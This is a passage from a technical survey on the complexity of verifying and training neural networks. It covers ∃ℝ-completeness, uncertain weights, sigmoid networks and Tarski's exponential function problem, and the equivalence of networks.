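Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the quantised network, because their specifications alone are in NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specification language in their introduction, but their own theorem for already quantised networks shows that the problem can stay in NP with bit-vector specifications. The known proofs of PSPACE-hardness all need widths written in binary, a specification that compares whole words bit by bit, and network arithmetic that moves information between bit positions. The binary widths are decisive, because every case is in NP when widths are written in unary.

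Bit widths used in practice, typically between 8 and 64, are tiny compared with the size of a network's description. PSPACE-hardness therefore can't explain why solvers handle only small quantised networks, although Henzinger and colleagues suggest it partly does. The staircases are a more plausible reason, since they prevent solvers from using linear programming.

In Henzinger and colleagues' experiments, the number of instances solved depended heavily on the encoding. They tested robustness on a 6-bit MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 nodes. Their method first bounds each node's range, then uses the bounds to remove impossible cases and shorten the words. It also reuses multiplications. At the smallest radius tested, it solved all 99 instances, compared with 92 for the better of two earlier configurations. At four times that radius, it solved 54 and the earlier one solved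 1. Most of the gain came from removing impossible cases. Without that step, the number solved across all radii fell from 318 to 88.

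## Polynomial constraints and the existential theory of the reals

In b-bit arithmetic, every solution has a known length. Over the real numbers, reachability for ReLU networks has short certificates because every constraint is linear once the activation pattern is fixed. If the constraints contain products of unknowns, short certificates may not exist, and the problem is often complete for ∃ℝ. This class lies between NP and PSPACE and contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Products of unknowns arise if the activation function is a non-linear polynomial, or if the weights are unknown, as they are during training and after a memory fault.

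### Why short certificates can fail

The function z² has a single piece, so a network of squaring nodes has no activation pattern to guess. The verification problem is then a system of polynomial equations instead of a linear program, and the system's solutions can be too long to serve as certificates.

The irrational solutions of x² = 2 are one example, but rational solutions can also be too long. The equations

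x₀ = ½, x₁ = x₀², x₂ = x₁², …, xₙ = xₙ₋₁²

have one solution, in which xₙ = 2^(−2ⁿ). In binary, this number has 2ⁿ digits after the point, which is over a billion for n = 30.

Schaefer and colleagues report a theorem by Erickson, van der Hoog and Miltzow that describes ∃ℝ as a version of NP with real-valued certificates. A problem is in ∃ℝ if and only if every yes-instance has a certificate, which may contain real numbers such as √2, that a real RAM can check in polynomial time. A real RAM is an idealised computer that stores real numbers and calculates with them exactly, one operation per step.

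### Sums and inverses are enough

To prove that a problem is ∃ℝ-hard, it helps to reduce from a complete problem with very simple constraints. One such problem is ETR-INV, which Abrahamsen, Adamaszek and Miltzow proved ∃ℝ-complete in 2018. Its variables lie between ½ and 2, and each constraint has the form x + y = z or xy = 1.

Inverses can replace general multiplication because of the identity

x² = x + 1/(1/(x − 1) − 1/x),

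which holds for every x except 0 and 1. For x = 3, the right-hand side is 3 + 1/(1/2 − 1/3) = 9. Squares then give products, since (y + z)² − (y − z)² = 4yz. The full reduction also has to shift and scale the variables to keep every intermediate value between ½ and 2.

Even a small ETR-INV instance can force an irrational solution. One such instance has variables u, x and y and constraints u·u = 1, y + u = x and xy = 1. The first constraint gives u = 1, because −1 is out of range, and the other two then give y² + y = 1. The only solution in range is y = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618 and x ≈ 1.618. The constructions below all use this instance as an example.

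### Polynomial activations

Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, proves that reachability is ∃ℝ-complete for every non-linear polynomial activation. Membership is straightforward, because each node contributes one polynomial equation. For hardness, squaring nodes can compute products by the formula

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

An ETR-INV instance therefore translates into a network with one hidden layer and one input per variable. The range and sum constraints are linear, so they go in the input specification. For each constraint xy = 1, the network has three squaring nodes and an output that combines them into xy, and the output specification requires this output to be 1.

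In the example, the inputs are u, x and y, and the input specification includes y + u = x. The hidden nodes compute u², x², y² and (x + y)². At the solution, their values are 1, about 2.618, about 0.382 and 5, so both outputs, u² and ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, equal 1. The network has only four hidden nodes, yet the only solution to the reachability question is irrational.

Other polynomials work too. For any quadratic activation q(z) = az² + bz + c,

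q(x + y) − q(x) − q(y) + q(0) = 2axy.

If f is a polynomial of degree greater than two, f(z + 1) − f(z) has degree one lower, so repeating this step eventually gives a quadratic. For example, (z + 1)³ − z³ = 3z² + 3z + 1. The number of nodes needed for each product depends only on the activation function, so the network stays small.

With squaring nodes, verification can be difficult even if the specification allows only one input. Suppose a program starts with the number 1, and each step adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. The problem PosSLP is to decide whether the last result is positive. The program can square numbers repeatedly, so this result can have exponentially many digits. A network of squaring nodes can carry out all the steps on the input 1, so PosSLP is a special case of reachability. By contrast, a ReLU network with only one allowed input can be verified by running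 it on that input.

According to Schaefer and colleagues, the best known upper bound for PosSLP is the third level of the counting hierarchy, a family of classes based on counting solutions, which they place far above NP. Their survey also includes the conjecture that PosSLP accounts for the whole gap between NP and ∃ℝ, meaning that a nondeterministic polynomial-time algorithm that could look up answers to PosSLP could solve every problem in ∃ℝ.

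The 2023 paper also proves ∃ℝ-hardness for the exponential function and several sigmoidal activations, but the equations for those nodes are not polynomial, so membership in ∃ℝ doesn't follow.

### A quadratic constraint outside the network

A non-linear specification need not affect complexity in the same way as a non-linear activation. For ReLU networks, local robustness under the Euclidean norm stays in coNP, although *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* suggests that, for robustness, moving from the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms to other ℓₚ norms raises the complexity from NP to ∃ℝ.

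A certificate of non-robustness can still consist of a rival class and an activation pattern. The inputs with this pattern at which the rival class scores at least as high form a region bounded by linear inequalities. Finding the point in this region closest to the original input means minimising a convex quadratic function under linear constraints, which takes polynomial time. This point is rational because it solves a system of linear equations.

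Wurm (2026) proves a similar result for a privacy property that limits how far apart two inputs with similar outputs can be. He explains that a single convex constraint on otherwise linear variables cannot encode an arbitrary polynomial system. Inside a network, later nodes can multiply the results of earlier multiplications, so the polynomial degree grows with depth.

### Training

Training reverses the roles of inputs and weights. The data specify inputs and their desired outputs, called labels, and the weights are unknown. The decision problem is whether some choice of weights and biases keeps the total error on the data below a given bound.

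Training neural networks has been known to be NP-hard for decades. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proves that it is ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer, three outputs and only identity nodes. The result still holds when every number in the data is 0 or 1 and the allowed error is 0.

The proof uses the fact that a signal passing through two connections is multiplied by both weights. To force xy = 1, take three inputs, two hidden nodes and one output, connected as follows:

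- the first input reaches the output through the weight x and then a weight of 1
- the second input reaches it through y and then z
- the third input reaches it through a weight of −1 and then the same z

A data point with input (0, 1, 0) and label 1 forces yz = 1. Another with input (1, 0, 1) and label 0 forces x − z = 0. An exact fit therefore requires xy = 1.

Addition constraints need no further connections. Abrahamsen and colleagues give each variable x four first-layer weights, which the data points force to equal x, −x, 1/x and −1/x. A data point imposes y + u = x by having label 0, a 1 at the inputs for y, u and −x, and a 0 at every other input. Any exact fit for the example instance has some irrational weights, although the data contain only zeros and ones.

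A training instance cannot set weights such as the 1 and −1 above. However, multiplying all weights into a hidden identity node by α and dividing all weights out of it by α does not change the network's function. One nonzero weight at each hidden node can therefore be assumed to be 1, and extra data points fix other weights relative to it.

The 2021 paper's reduction depends on leaving out many connections. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) points out that these instances would be easy to train with all connections present. The 2021 paper also only sketches how its proof might extend to ReLU nodes. The 2022 paper proves that training fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs is ∃ℝ-complete, even with an allowed error of 0 and only 13 different labels.

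With one output, the same problem is in NP. A hidden node contributes c·max(0, a·x + b) to the output, where a, b and c are unknown. Multiplying a and b by |c| lets us assume that c is 1 or −1. A certificate for an exact fit lists these signs and the nodes that are active on each data point. The remaining constraints on a and b are linear, because x is known.

With two outputs, the node has a second outgoing weight c′. Rescaling can set the magnitude of c or c′ to 1, but not both. If c is 1, the second output receives c′·(a·x + b), which contains products of unknown weights. Bertschinger and colleagues base their reduction on this non-linear dependence between the outputs.

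They also prove that, for every algebraic number α (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients), some training instance has an exact solution that uses α, but no exact solution whose weights and biases all lie in a number field that does not contain α. For example, some instances require the cube root of 2. No fixed-point or floating-point format can represent such a solution exactly, however many digits the format has.

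In practice, training only needs to reach a small error, which rounded weights may achieve. It is not known whether approximate training is in NP. For sigmoid nodes, it is not even known whether exact training is decidable. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) shows that this question is equivalent to a long-standing open problem about the exponential function.

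### Uncertain weights

A trained network's weights can also differ from their intended values. Radiation or an attacker can flip bits in memory, and analog chips store weights only approximately. Wurm studies whether some weights within given tolerances and some allowed input produce an output in a specified unsafe set. These weight errors are unknowns in the verification problem, unlike Soltanalian's random noise, which is added before verification begins.

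His model distinguishes stored weights from connections because several connections can share one stored weight. In a convolutional layer, for example, a fault in one memory cell changes the weight of many connections.

To prove that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for identity nodes, Wurm uses a network with one input, fixed at 1. Each ETR-INV variable is stored as the weight of a connection from this input to a separate node, so the node's value equals the weight. The output specification includes sums such as y + u = x as linear equations on the node values.

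The inversion gadget for xy = 1 adds a stored weight q that two connections share. One connection leads from the node for x to a new node m, so m = qx. The other leads from the input to a new node o, so o = q. The output specification requires o = y and m = 1, which gives xy = 1. In the example, q and y are both about 0.618, and x is about 1.618. All node values are positive, so replacing the identity nodes with ReLU nodes does not change these values.

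The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if every tolerance is at most P⁻ᶜ, where P is the number of stored weights and c is any fixed constant. The proof starts from a version of ETR-INV in which each variable has its own short interval. If x is within 0.001 of 1, the curve xy = 1 differs from the line x + y = 2 by only about a millionth. Even this small curvature can encode products, because the solutions have unlimited precision.

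A safety certificate for a ReLU network must cover all weights within the tolerances and all allowed inputs. Deciding whether the network is safe for all of them is ∀ℝ-complete. To show this, Wurm writes each equation in the gadgets as ℓ = 0, computes |ℓ| = max(0, ℓ) + max(0, −ℓ) with two ReLU nodes, and adds up these absolute values. The sum is positive for all permitted weights exactly when the ETR-INV instance has no solution, so the output specification needs only one strict inequality.

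Wurm leaves open whether this safety problem is also ∀ℝ-hard for identity nodes, which cannot compute absolute values. Squares can replace absolute values if any number of connections can share a stored weight. An identity network without biases multiplies its input by a number that depends on the weights. If it maps 1 to ℓ, a second copy with the same weights maps ℓ to ℓ². Adding these squares gives the required positive sum, so the problem is also ∀ℝ-complete for identity nodes.

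He also leaves open the complexity of the unsafe-output question when each stored weight belongs to only one connection and has its own tolerance. This case is in NP. Suppose a weight q between ½ and 2 connects a node with value x to the next layer, and let t = qx. If x is at least 0 and nothing else depends on q, the condition on t is simply

x/2 ≤ t ≤ 2x.

If x is negative, the inequalities reverse. A certificate can therefore list the sign of every node value, along with the activation pattern for ReLU nodes, and linear programming can then determine whether the resulting inequalities have a solution.

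The problem is also NP-hard, even for identity nodes and any tolerance δ. Let an input x range from −1 to 1 and a weight q from 1 − δ to 1 + δ. The output qx − x is at most δ|x|, so requiring it to equal δ forces x to be 1 or −1. These values represent true and false, and a 3-SAT clause is satisfied if its three literal values sum to at least −1.

The third open case is a network with only one uncertain weight. If a single connection uses this weight and all nodes compute the identity, two linear programs are enough, one for each sign of the value that the weight multiplies. If several connections share the weight, the complexity is still unknown.

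### Consequences for mixed-integer encodings

The table compares which unknowns get multiplied in each problem.

| Problem | Products of unknowns | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, ReLU nodes | None once the activation pattern is fixed | NP-complete |
| Reachability, polynomial activation | Node values with node values | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Training, one hidden ReLU layer, one output | None after rescaling, for an exact fit | NP-complete |
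| Training, one hidden ReLU layer, two outputs | Weights with weights | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Uncertain weights, each on one connection | Replaceable by linear inequalities | NP-complete |
| Uncertain weights, each on up to two connections | Weights with node values | ∃ℝ-complete |

In the mixed-integer programs that some verifiers use, the weights are constants. Adding uncertain weights as variables would introduce products of variables into the constraints, making them nonlinear. Wurm notes that verification with uncertain weights has no polynomial-size mixed-integer linear encoding in general unless NP = ∃ℝ.

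He concludes that current complete verifiers cannot handle analog hardware, where every weight has a small tolerance. The theorem supports this conclusion for networks that reuse stored weights. But in an ordinary fully connected network, each weight belongs to one connection, so a mixed-integer program can use the linear inequalities above, with an extra 0-or-1 variable for the sign of each node value.

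Restricting the weights to finitely many values also keeps the problem in NP. For example, a single bit flip in an 8-bit weight can produce only eight other values. A certificate can list the faulty weights and the activation pattern, which leaves only linear constraints. The distinction between continuous and finite choices also matters for network repair, which must find new weights that are safe on every allowed input.

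For continuous shared weights, Wurm suggests methods from polynomial optimisation, such as semidefinite relaxations and splitting the weight intervals into smaller ones. Bertschinger and colleagues know of no general-purpose solver for ∃ℝ-complete problems comparable to those for NP-complete problems, and the exact algorithms they cite take time at least exponential in the number of variables. Specialised heuristics can still solve many practical instances of some ∃ℝ-complete problems, such as the art gallery problem, which asks how few guards can watch a polygonal room.

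## Sigmoid and tanh networks and Tarski's exponential function problem

Polynomial activations keep verification inside ∃ℝ, and therefore inside PSPACE. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) rises from −1 to 1. Both involve the exponential function, so their equations are not polynomial. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, changing the weights and biases turns a network of one kind into a network of the other. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can verify all such networks exactly. This question is closely tied to the exponential function problem, which the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the mid-twentieth century.

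### Tarski's theorem and his open question

Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide the truth of every sentence about the real numbers that uses only +, ×, <, =, integers, "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". The algorithm removes the quantifiers one at a time. For example, it replaces "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" with b² − 4c ≥ 0. Once the last quantifier is gone, only a statement about specific integers remains.

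Tarski also asked whether such an algorithm exists for sentences that may contain eˣ. This question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, has been open since the 1950s, and Bollig still lists its status as unknown.

The theory of the real numbers with sine instead of eˣ is undecidable. A number x is an integer exactly when sin(πx) = 0, and π can be defined as the only zero of sine between 3 and 4. Sentences with sine can therefore state that a polynomial equation has an integer solution, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a sentence is true. This argument fails for eˣ because the set of integers cannot be defined with it. Work that Alex Wilkie published in 1996 implies that any set of real numbers definable with eˣ consists of finitely many points and intervals.

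### Schanuel's conjecture

The main obstacle for eˣ is recognising when an expression with nested exponentials equals 0. Computing enough digits will show that a nonzero expression is not 0, but no finite number of digits can prove that an expression is 0.

Schanuel's conjecture, from number theory, says roughly that exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations except those that follow from the rule eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃeᵇ. The precise statement starts with n complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, which means that no combination of them with rational coefficients equals 0 unless all the coefficients are 0. The conjecture is that at least n of the 2n numbers

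z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ

are algebraically independent, which means that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients relates them. For the single number 1, this says that e is transcendental (not a root of any such polynomial), which Hermite proved in 1873. For the pair 1 and πi, it says that no such polynomial relates e and π. Nobody has proved even that e + π is irrational.

Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that if Schanuel's conjecture is true, the theory of the real numbers with eˣ is decidable. Roughly, an expression can then be 0 only for an algebraic reason that a systematic search will find. An algorithm can run this search while computing more and more digits of the expression, and it will eventually either find such a reason or establish that the expression is not 0. They also showed that decidability is equivalent to a weaker statement, that one can compute a bound on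 how close to 0 certain exponential expressions can come without being 0. An algorithm could use this bound to determine how many digits are enough.

### From networks to formulas

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, connected this theory to verification. A sigmoid node with weighted sum z and value y satisfies

(eᶻ + 1)·y = eᶻ,

and the weighted sums are linear equations. A verification problem for a network with rational weights is therefore a sentence about the real numbers with eˣ, even if the specification contains polynomial constraints. It follows that exact verification is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

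For networks with one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues also give a theorem that doesn't need the conjecture. If each input x ranges over an interval, the inputs appear only in exponents, so substituting t = e^(x/d) for each input, with a suitable integer d, leaves only polynomial constraints. However, the theorem requires eᵇ to be rational for every hidden-layer bias b, and e^(α/d) to be rational for every endpoint α of an input interval. Ivanov and colleagues describe their assumptions as mild, but e^q is irrational for every nonzero rational q. If the biases and endpoints are rational, the theorem therefore covers only networks whose hidden-layer biases are all 0, and only on the single input 0.

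These conditions turn out to be unnecessary, as an example shows. Suppose a network computes y = σ(2x) − σ(x), and the question is whether y can reach 0.15 for some x between 0 and 1. With t = eˣ, the output is

y = t(t − 1)/((1 + t)(1 + t²)),

and the condition y ≥ 0.15 becomes (t − 3)(3t² − 8t − 1) ≤ 0. For positive t, this holds exactly when t lies between (4 + √19)/3 ≈ 2.786 and 3. The allowed values of t end at e ≈ 2.718, so the answer is no. Because e is transcendental, it cannot equal an algebraic number such as (4 + √19)/3, so a few digits are always enough to compare them.

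The same argument works for every sigmoid network with one hidden layer, rational weights and biases, and linear specifications on the inputs and outputs. All the exponential constants are powers of one transcendental number, e^(1/D) for some integer D. Tarski's algorithm reduces the problem to finding the signs of polynomials with integer coefficients at that number. A nonzero polynomial of this kind cannot be 0 at a transcendental number, so computing enough digits of its value always determines its sign. Reachability for these networks is therefore decidable, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture holds.

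A second hidden layer can put numbers such as σ(1) = e/(1 + e) into an exponent. The argument would then require e and e^σ(1) to be algebraically independent, which Schanuel's conjecture implies but nobody has proved. The difficulty arises even if the specification allows only one input, because the output for that input may equal the threshold exactly.

### A lower bound from the addition formula

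Although the one-layer problem is decidable, it is at least as hard as every problem in ∃ℝ. Besides Wurm's 2023 proof for several sigmoidal functions, there is a direct one for tanh, which uses the addition formula

tanh(a + b) = (tanh a + tanh b)/(1 + tanh a · tanh b).

The reduction starts from ETR-INV, with its variables between ½ and 2 and its constraints x + y = z and xy = 1. For each variable x, the network has an input a, and x is represented by tanh(a) + 5/4. There is one additional input b, and the output specification requires tanh(b) = 4/5. The addition formula then gives

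tanh(a + b) = 5/4 − 9/(16x).

The constraint xy = 1 therefore becomes the linear condition tanh(a + b) = 5/4 − 9y/16 on the node values. The range and sum constraints are linear too.

In the ETR-INV instance from the previous section, x ≈ 1.618 and y ≈ 0.618. The corresponding node values are tanh(a) ≈ 0.368 and tanh(a + b) ≈ 0.902, and 5/4 − 9y/16 is also about 0.902. The network's single hidden layer has one node for each variable, one for b, and one for each inversion constraint.

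No matching upper bound is known. Abrahamsen and colleagues point out that the real RAM, the machine model used to check certificates for problems in ∃ℝ, does not support the sigmoid function.

### From formulas back to networks

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove the converse of the result in *Verisig*. They consider networks that may contain sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU nodes, where NLReLU is the activation function ln(max(0, z) + 1). Their specifications combine linear inequalities using "and", "or" and "not", and a single inequality can involve both inputs and outputs. They show that an algorithm for verifying all these networks exists if and only if the theory of the real numbers with eˣ is decidable.

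The proof first recovers the natural logarithm by running nodes backwards. A specification can make a an input and require the sigmoid node's value σ(a) to equal x, which forces a to be the inverse sigmoid of x. For x between 0 and 1, the proof uses three nodes:

- σ(a) = x gives a = ln x − ln(1 − x)
- tanh(b) = x gives 2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
- an NLReLU node applied to x gives c = ln(1 + x)

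Adding these up gives a − 2b + c = ln x. For x = ½, the values are a = 0, 2b ≈ 1.099 and c ≈ 0.405, so the result is about −0.693, which is ln ½. For x ≥ 1, one NLReLU node applied to x − 1 gives ln x.

The logarithm provides both missing operations, exponentiation and multiplication. The equation y = eˣ is equivalent to x = ln y. For positive numbers, uv = w is equivalent to ln u + ln v = ln w, and the specification can handle zero and negative numbers as separate cases.

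### Why existential queries are enough

Answering a verification query only requires deciding whether there is a suitable input, while the sentences in Tarski's problem can mix "for all" and "there is". Wilkie proved that every formula with eˣ is equivalent to one that uses only "there is". However, Isac and colleagues know of no way to compute that formula, so they cannot use his theorem directly.

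The proof replaces eˣ with e^(1/(1 + x²)), whose values lie between 1 and e. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that for this function an algorithm *can* turn every formula into an equivalent one whose only quantifiers are "there is", and that if the theory with this function is decidable, so is the theory with eˣ. Multiplication and the logarithm are enough to express y = e^(1/(1 + x²)), through the equations v = x², u(v + 1) = 1 and u = ln y. An algorithm for verification queries would therefore settle Tarski's problem.

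### Which activations and specifications the equivalence needs

Isac and colleagues leave open whether the theorem still holds without NLReLU. It appears to, because the tanh gadget for xy = 1 can replace the logarithm. For |s| ≤ ½, the identity

1/(1 − s) + 1/(1 + s) = 2/(1 − s²)

gives s² from three reciprocals, and squares give products of bounded numbers. Unbounded numbers can be avoided, since every real number equals s/(1 − s²) for some s between −1 and 1, and multiplying out the denominators leaves polynomial equations in bounded variables. To get eʷ for w between 0 and 1, let q = tanh(w/2) and require eʷ(1 − q) = 1 + q.

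The last step uses w both as the input of a node and as a number in other constraints. This is possible if the specification relates inputs to outputs, or if the network has ReLU nodes, which can pass w to the output unchanged. The decidable case above has neither, because its network has a single layer of sigmoid nodes and its specification constrains inputs and outputs separately. Adding ReLU nodes to that layer therefore makes the problem as hard as Tarski's.

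The form of the specification matters less when ReLU nodes are available. In a second theorem, Isac and colleagues take any query whose specification combines linear inequalities on the outputs and reduce it to whether a single output can be at least 0. Their construction adds nodes for each "and" and "not". It also adds an input ε between 0 (excluded) and 1 to handle strict inequalities, since y < 0 holds exactly when −ε − y ≥ 0 for some such ε.

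As printed, this construction fails for "or", which it builds from "and" and "not". For the condition "y₁ ≥ 0 or y₂ ≥ 0", the new output is

−ε + max(0, ε + y₁) + max(0, ε + y₂).

With y₁ = y₂ = −½ and ε = 1, this equals 0, so the query succeeds although neither inequality holds. One can repair the construction by applying "not" only to single inequalities and using the larger of y₁ and y₂ for "or".

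### Training

Hankala and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for training, where the weights are the unknowns. For any activation function f, training networks with f and identity nodes is polynomial-time equivalent to the existential theory of the reals with f added. This theory already includes multiplication, so σ and eˣ can each be defined from the other. Exact training of sigmoid networks is therefore decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. Exact training is undecidable when the activation is sine.

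The paper also identifies equations as a source of the difficulty. The solutions of a formula with only strict inequalities form an open set, so if the formula has a solution, it has a rational one. An algorithm can try all rational candidates with increasing precision until it confirms one. This works for sigmoid and even for sine, but the search never ends if there is no solution.

### What a tolerance changes

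Whether exact verification of sigmoid networks is decidable is an open question. None of these theorems rules it out, and a proof of Schanuel's conjecture would show that it is decidable. For common properties, the unresolved instances are very special. Suppose a property requires the output to be at most t on a closed box, and let M be the largest output there.

- If M > t, testing rational inputs with increasing precision eventually finds a violation.
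- If M < t, splitting the box into smaller boxes and bounding the output on each eventually proves the property.
- If M = t, the property holds, but neither procedure ever stops.

The network σ(x) + σ(−x), whose output is always exactly 1, illustrates the last case. Bounding the output on small enough boxes shows that it is at most 1 + δ for any positive δ, but may never show that it is at most 1. Algebra proves the bound of 1 for this network, but no general method is known for deeper networks.

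Gao, Avigad and Clarke introduced δ-decidability in 2012. Given a formula that describes a counterexample and a tolerance δ > 0, a δ-decision procedure returns one of two answers: the formula has no solution, or it has one after every constraint is relaxed by δ. If both are true, the procedure may return either. Gao, Avigad and Clarke proved that such a procedure exists for all formulas whose variables have bounded ranges and whose functions a computer can approximate to any precision. Ivanov and colleagues apply this result to sigmoid networks.

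An answer of "no solution" proves the original property, but a relaxed solution may be a false alarm that satisfies the original constraints only to within δ. The theorem also covers sine, whose exact theory over the reals is undecidable, so decidability with a tolerance is not evidence that the exact problem is decidable.

Verification is decidable, and even in NP, if a tolerance is allowed. Isac and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Ruan and colleagues that approximating the range of a network's output within ε is NP-complete if its activations have finite Lipschitz constants. Sälzer and Lange reject Ruan and colleagues' hardness proof, but NP-hardness follows from other reductions.

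*Iterated Narrow Networks* states its version for networks with six nodes per layer and any activation function that satisfies these assumptions:

- The function is continuous and not a polynomial.
- At some point, it is continuously differentiable with a nonzero slope.
- An algorithm can approximate its values in polynomial time, and can also compute a bound on its slope over any bounded interval in polynomial time.

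Sigmoid, tanh, arctan and GELU (common in language models) all qualify. The hardness proof replaces each ReLU node in the preprint's width-4 construction with smooth nodes that closely approximate it, adding two nodes per layer.

The preprint's proof of membership in NP has a gap. The certificate must be an input with few digits, and the proof takes the bound on its size from ReLU networks by citing a lemma that approximates ReLU nodes by smooth ones. The proof would instead need a lemma that approximates smooth nodes by ReLU nodes.

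Rounding the input to enough digits changes the network's output only slightly. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so if a tanh network has ten layers and each weight matrix magnifies differences by at most 100, the whole network magnifies them by at most 10²⁰. Moving the input by 10⁻²³ then changes the output by at most 0.001. In general, the number of digits needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the number of digits in δ. To keep the rounded input inside the allowed region, one can write the original input as a weighted average of the region's corners and round the weights.

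Verification tools can prove properties of sigmoid networks without solving the exact problem, by computing a set that contains every reachable output. *Verisig* does this with differential equations. For a node with weighted sum z, the function g(s) = σ(sz) starts at ½ and satisfies g′ = z·g·(1 − g), so solving this equation from s = 0 to s = 1 gives σ(z). This turns the network into a hybrid system, which switches to a new set of differential equations at each layer, and existing tools for hybrid systems can bound its outputs.

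Ivanov and colleagues used this method to verify that one network drives an underpowered car up a hill and that another steers a quadrotor to its goal without collisions. They also compared it with a mixed-integer program that approximates each sigmoid with linear pieces. At similar levels of approximation, the mixed-integer program was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while their method's running time grew linearly.

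## Equivalence, monotonicity and other properties that compare inputs or networks

Local robustness concerns inputs near one given point. A global property covers every input the network may receive, and a relational property compares two runs of one network or runs of two different networks. Monotonicity, which requires that the output not fall when one input rises and the others stay the same, is both global and relational. According to Wurm, regulation requires this of some credit scores, so that a risk score does not fall when a risk factor rises. For ReLU networks, checking the common properties of this kind is no harder in the worst case than ordinary verification, and checking some of them is easier when the network has one hidden layer.

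### From quantifiers to complexity classes

Wurm derives membership results for such properties from one lemma, which translates a network into a formula of real addition. This language describes real numbers with +, <, =, rational coefficients, "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers, but it cannot multiply two variables. A ReLU node with weighted sum z and value y becomes

(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

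The conjunction of these formulas, one per node, holds exactly when the variables have the values the network computes. Its length is proportional to the network's size. The same construction works for any activation made of finitely many linear pieces with rational coefficients.

Sontag's 1985 theorem states that deciding sentences of real addition with k alternating quantifier blocks is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy, which is Σₖᵖ if the first block is "there is" and Πₖᵖ if it is "for all". A network's node values need their own variables, but these don't add a quantifier block, because the inputs determine the values. For example, "for all x" becomes "for all x and y, if y lists the node values on x, then …".

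A quantifier block can contain any number of variables, so it can cover two inputs and two copies of the network. A property that begins "for all x and x′" and has no further quantifiers is therefore in coNP. A certificate for a violation is one activation pattern per copy, and a single linear program checks both patterns.

The quantifiers used to express a property give only an upper bound on the complexity of deciding it, because the sentences that express the property may be easier to decide than other sentences with the same quantifiers.

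### Equivalence of two networks

Two networks are equivalent if they give the same output on every input. Engineers who simplify a network need to know, for example, whether they can delete some hidden nodes without changing the function it computes. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* shows that this problem and the problem of deciding equivalence reduce to each other in linear time.

One can decide whether two networks are equivalent by running them side by side, subtracting their outputs and checking whether the difference is 0 on every input. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves that this check takes polynomial time with one hidden layer and is coNP-complete for every fixed number of hidden layers greater than one.

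With one hidden layer, each node bends the function along the hyperplane where its weighted sum is 0, by the same amount everywhere on that hyperplane. Bends on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. As in the convexity test for such networks, the algorithm groups the nodes that share a hyperplane and adds up the bends in each group. If a node has output weight a and its weighted sum is c times the group's common expression, its bend is a·|c|. If every group adds up to 0, the difference is linear plus a constant. With n inputs, evaluating it at n + 1 suitable points then determines whether it is 0.

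Swapping x₁ and x₂ in the three-node network max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) gives a second network that computes the same function. In the difference of the two networks, the nodes for x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both bend along the line x₁ = x₂ and have output weights 1 and −1, so their bends cancel. The bends along x₁ = 0 also cancel, as do those along x₂ = 0. The difference is therefore affine, and since it is 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 0 everywhere and the networks are equivalent.

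A second hidden layer can cut off the negative part of a function f, as in the hardness proof for the Lipschitz constant. The result is equivalent to the zero network exactly when f is never positive, so equivalence inherits the hardness of positivity. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* mentions this argument but also gives a direct reduction from satisfiability. For a formula with n variables, it uses

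f(x) = 1/(n + 1) − (distances) − (penalties).

Each distance is between xᵢ and the nearer of 0 and 1, and the clause penalties are the same as in Sälzer and Lange's network with one hidden layer. At a satisfying assignment, both sums are 0 and f is positive. If the formula is unsatisfiable, f is never positive.

This construction also shows why random testing is a poor check for equivalence. If a formula with 20 variables has one satisfying assignment, max(0, f) differs from 0 on less than 4 × 10⁻²⁷ of the unit cube's volume.

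For ℓ ≥ 3, deciding whether two ℓ-layer networks are *not* equivalent is also W[ℓ−2]-hard when parameterized by the input dimension. This follows from the parameterized hardness of positivity, with one layer added to cut off the negative part of the output.

### Tolerances and predicted classes

A compressed network rarely computes exactly the same function as the original. Two weaker requirements are that the outputs always differ by at most ε, or that both networks always predict the same class (top-1 equivalence). Both properties use only "for all" quantifiers, so checking them is in coNP, but it is already hard for networks with one hidden layer.

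The multicoloured-clique network from the section on input dimension shows this. Its output is never negative, and its maximum is a known number T if the clique exists and at most T − 1 otherwise. It therefore stays within ε = T − 1 of the zero network exactly when there is no clique. For the top-1 version, we add a second output with constant value T − ½ and compare the result with a network that always predicts class 2.

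| Question about two networks | One hidden layer | Two or more hidden layers (fixed number) |
|---|---|---|
| Are the outputs always equal? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do the outputs always differ by at most ε? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Do they always predict the same class? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

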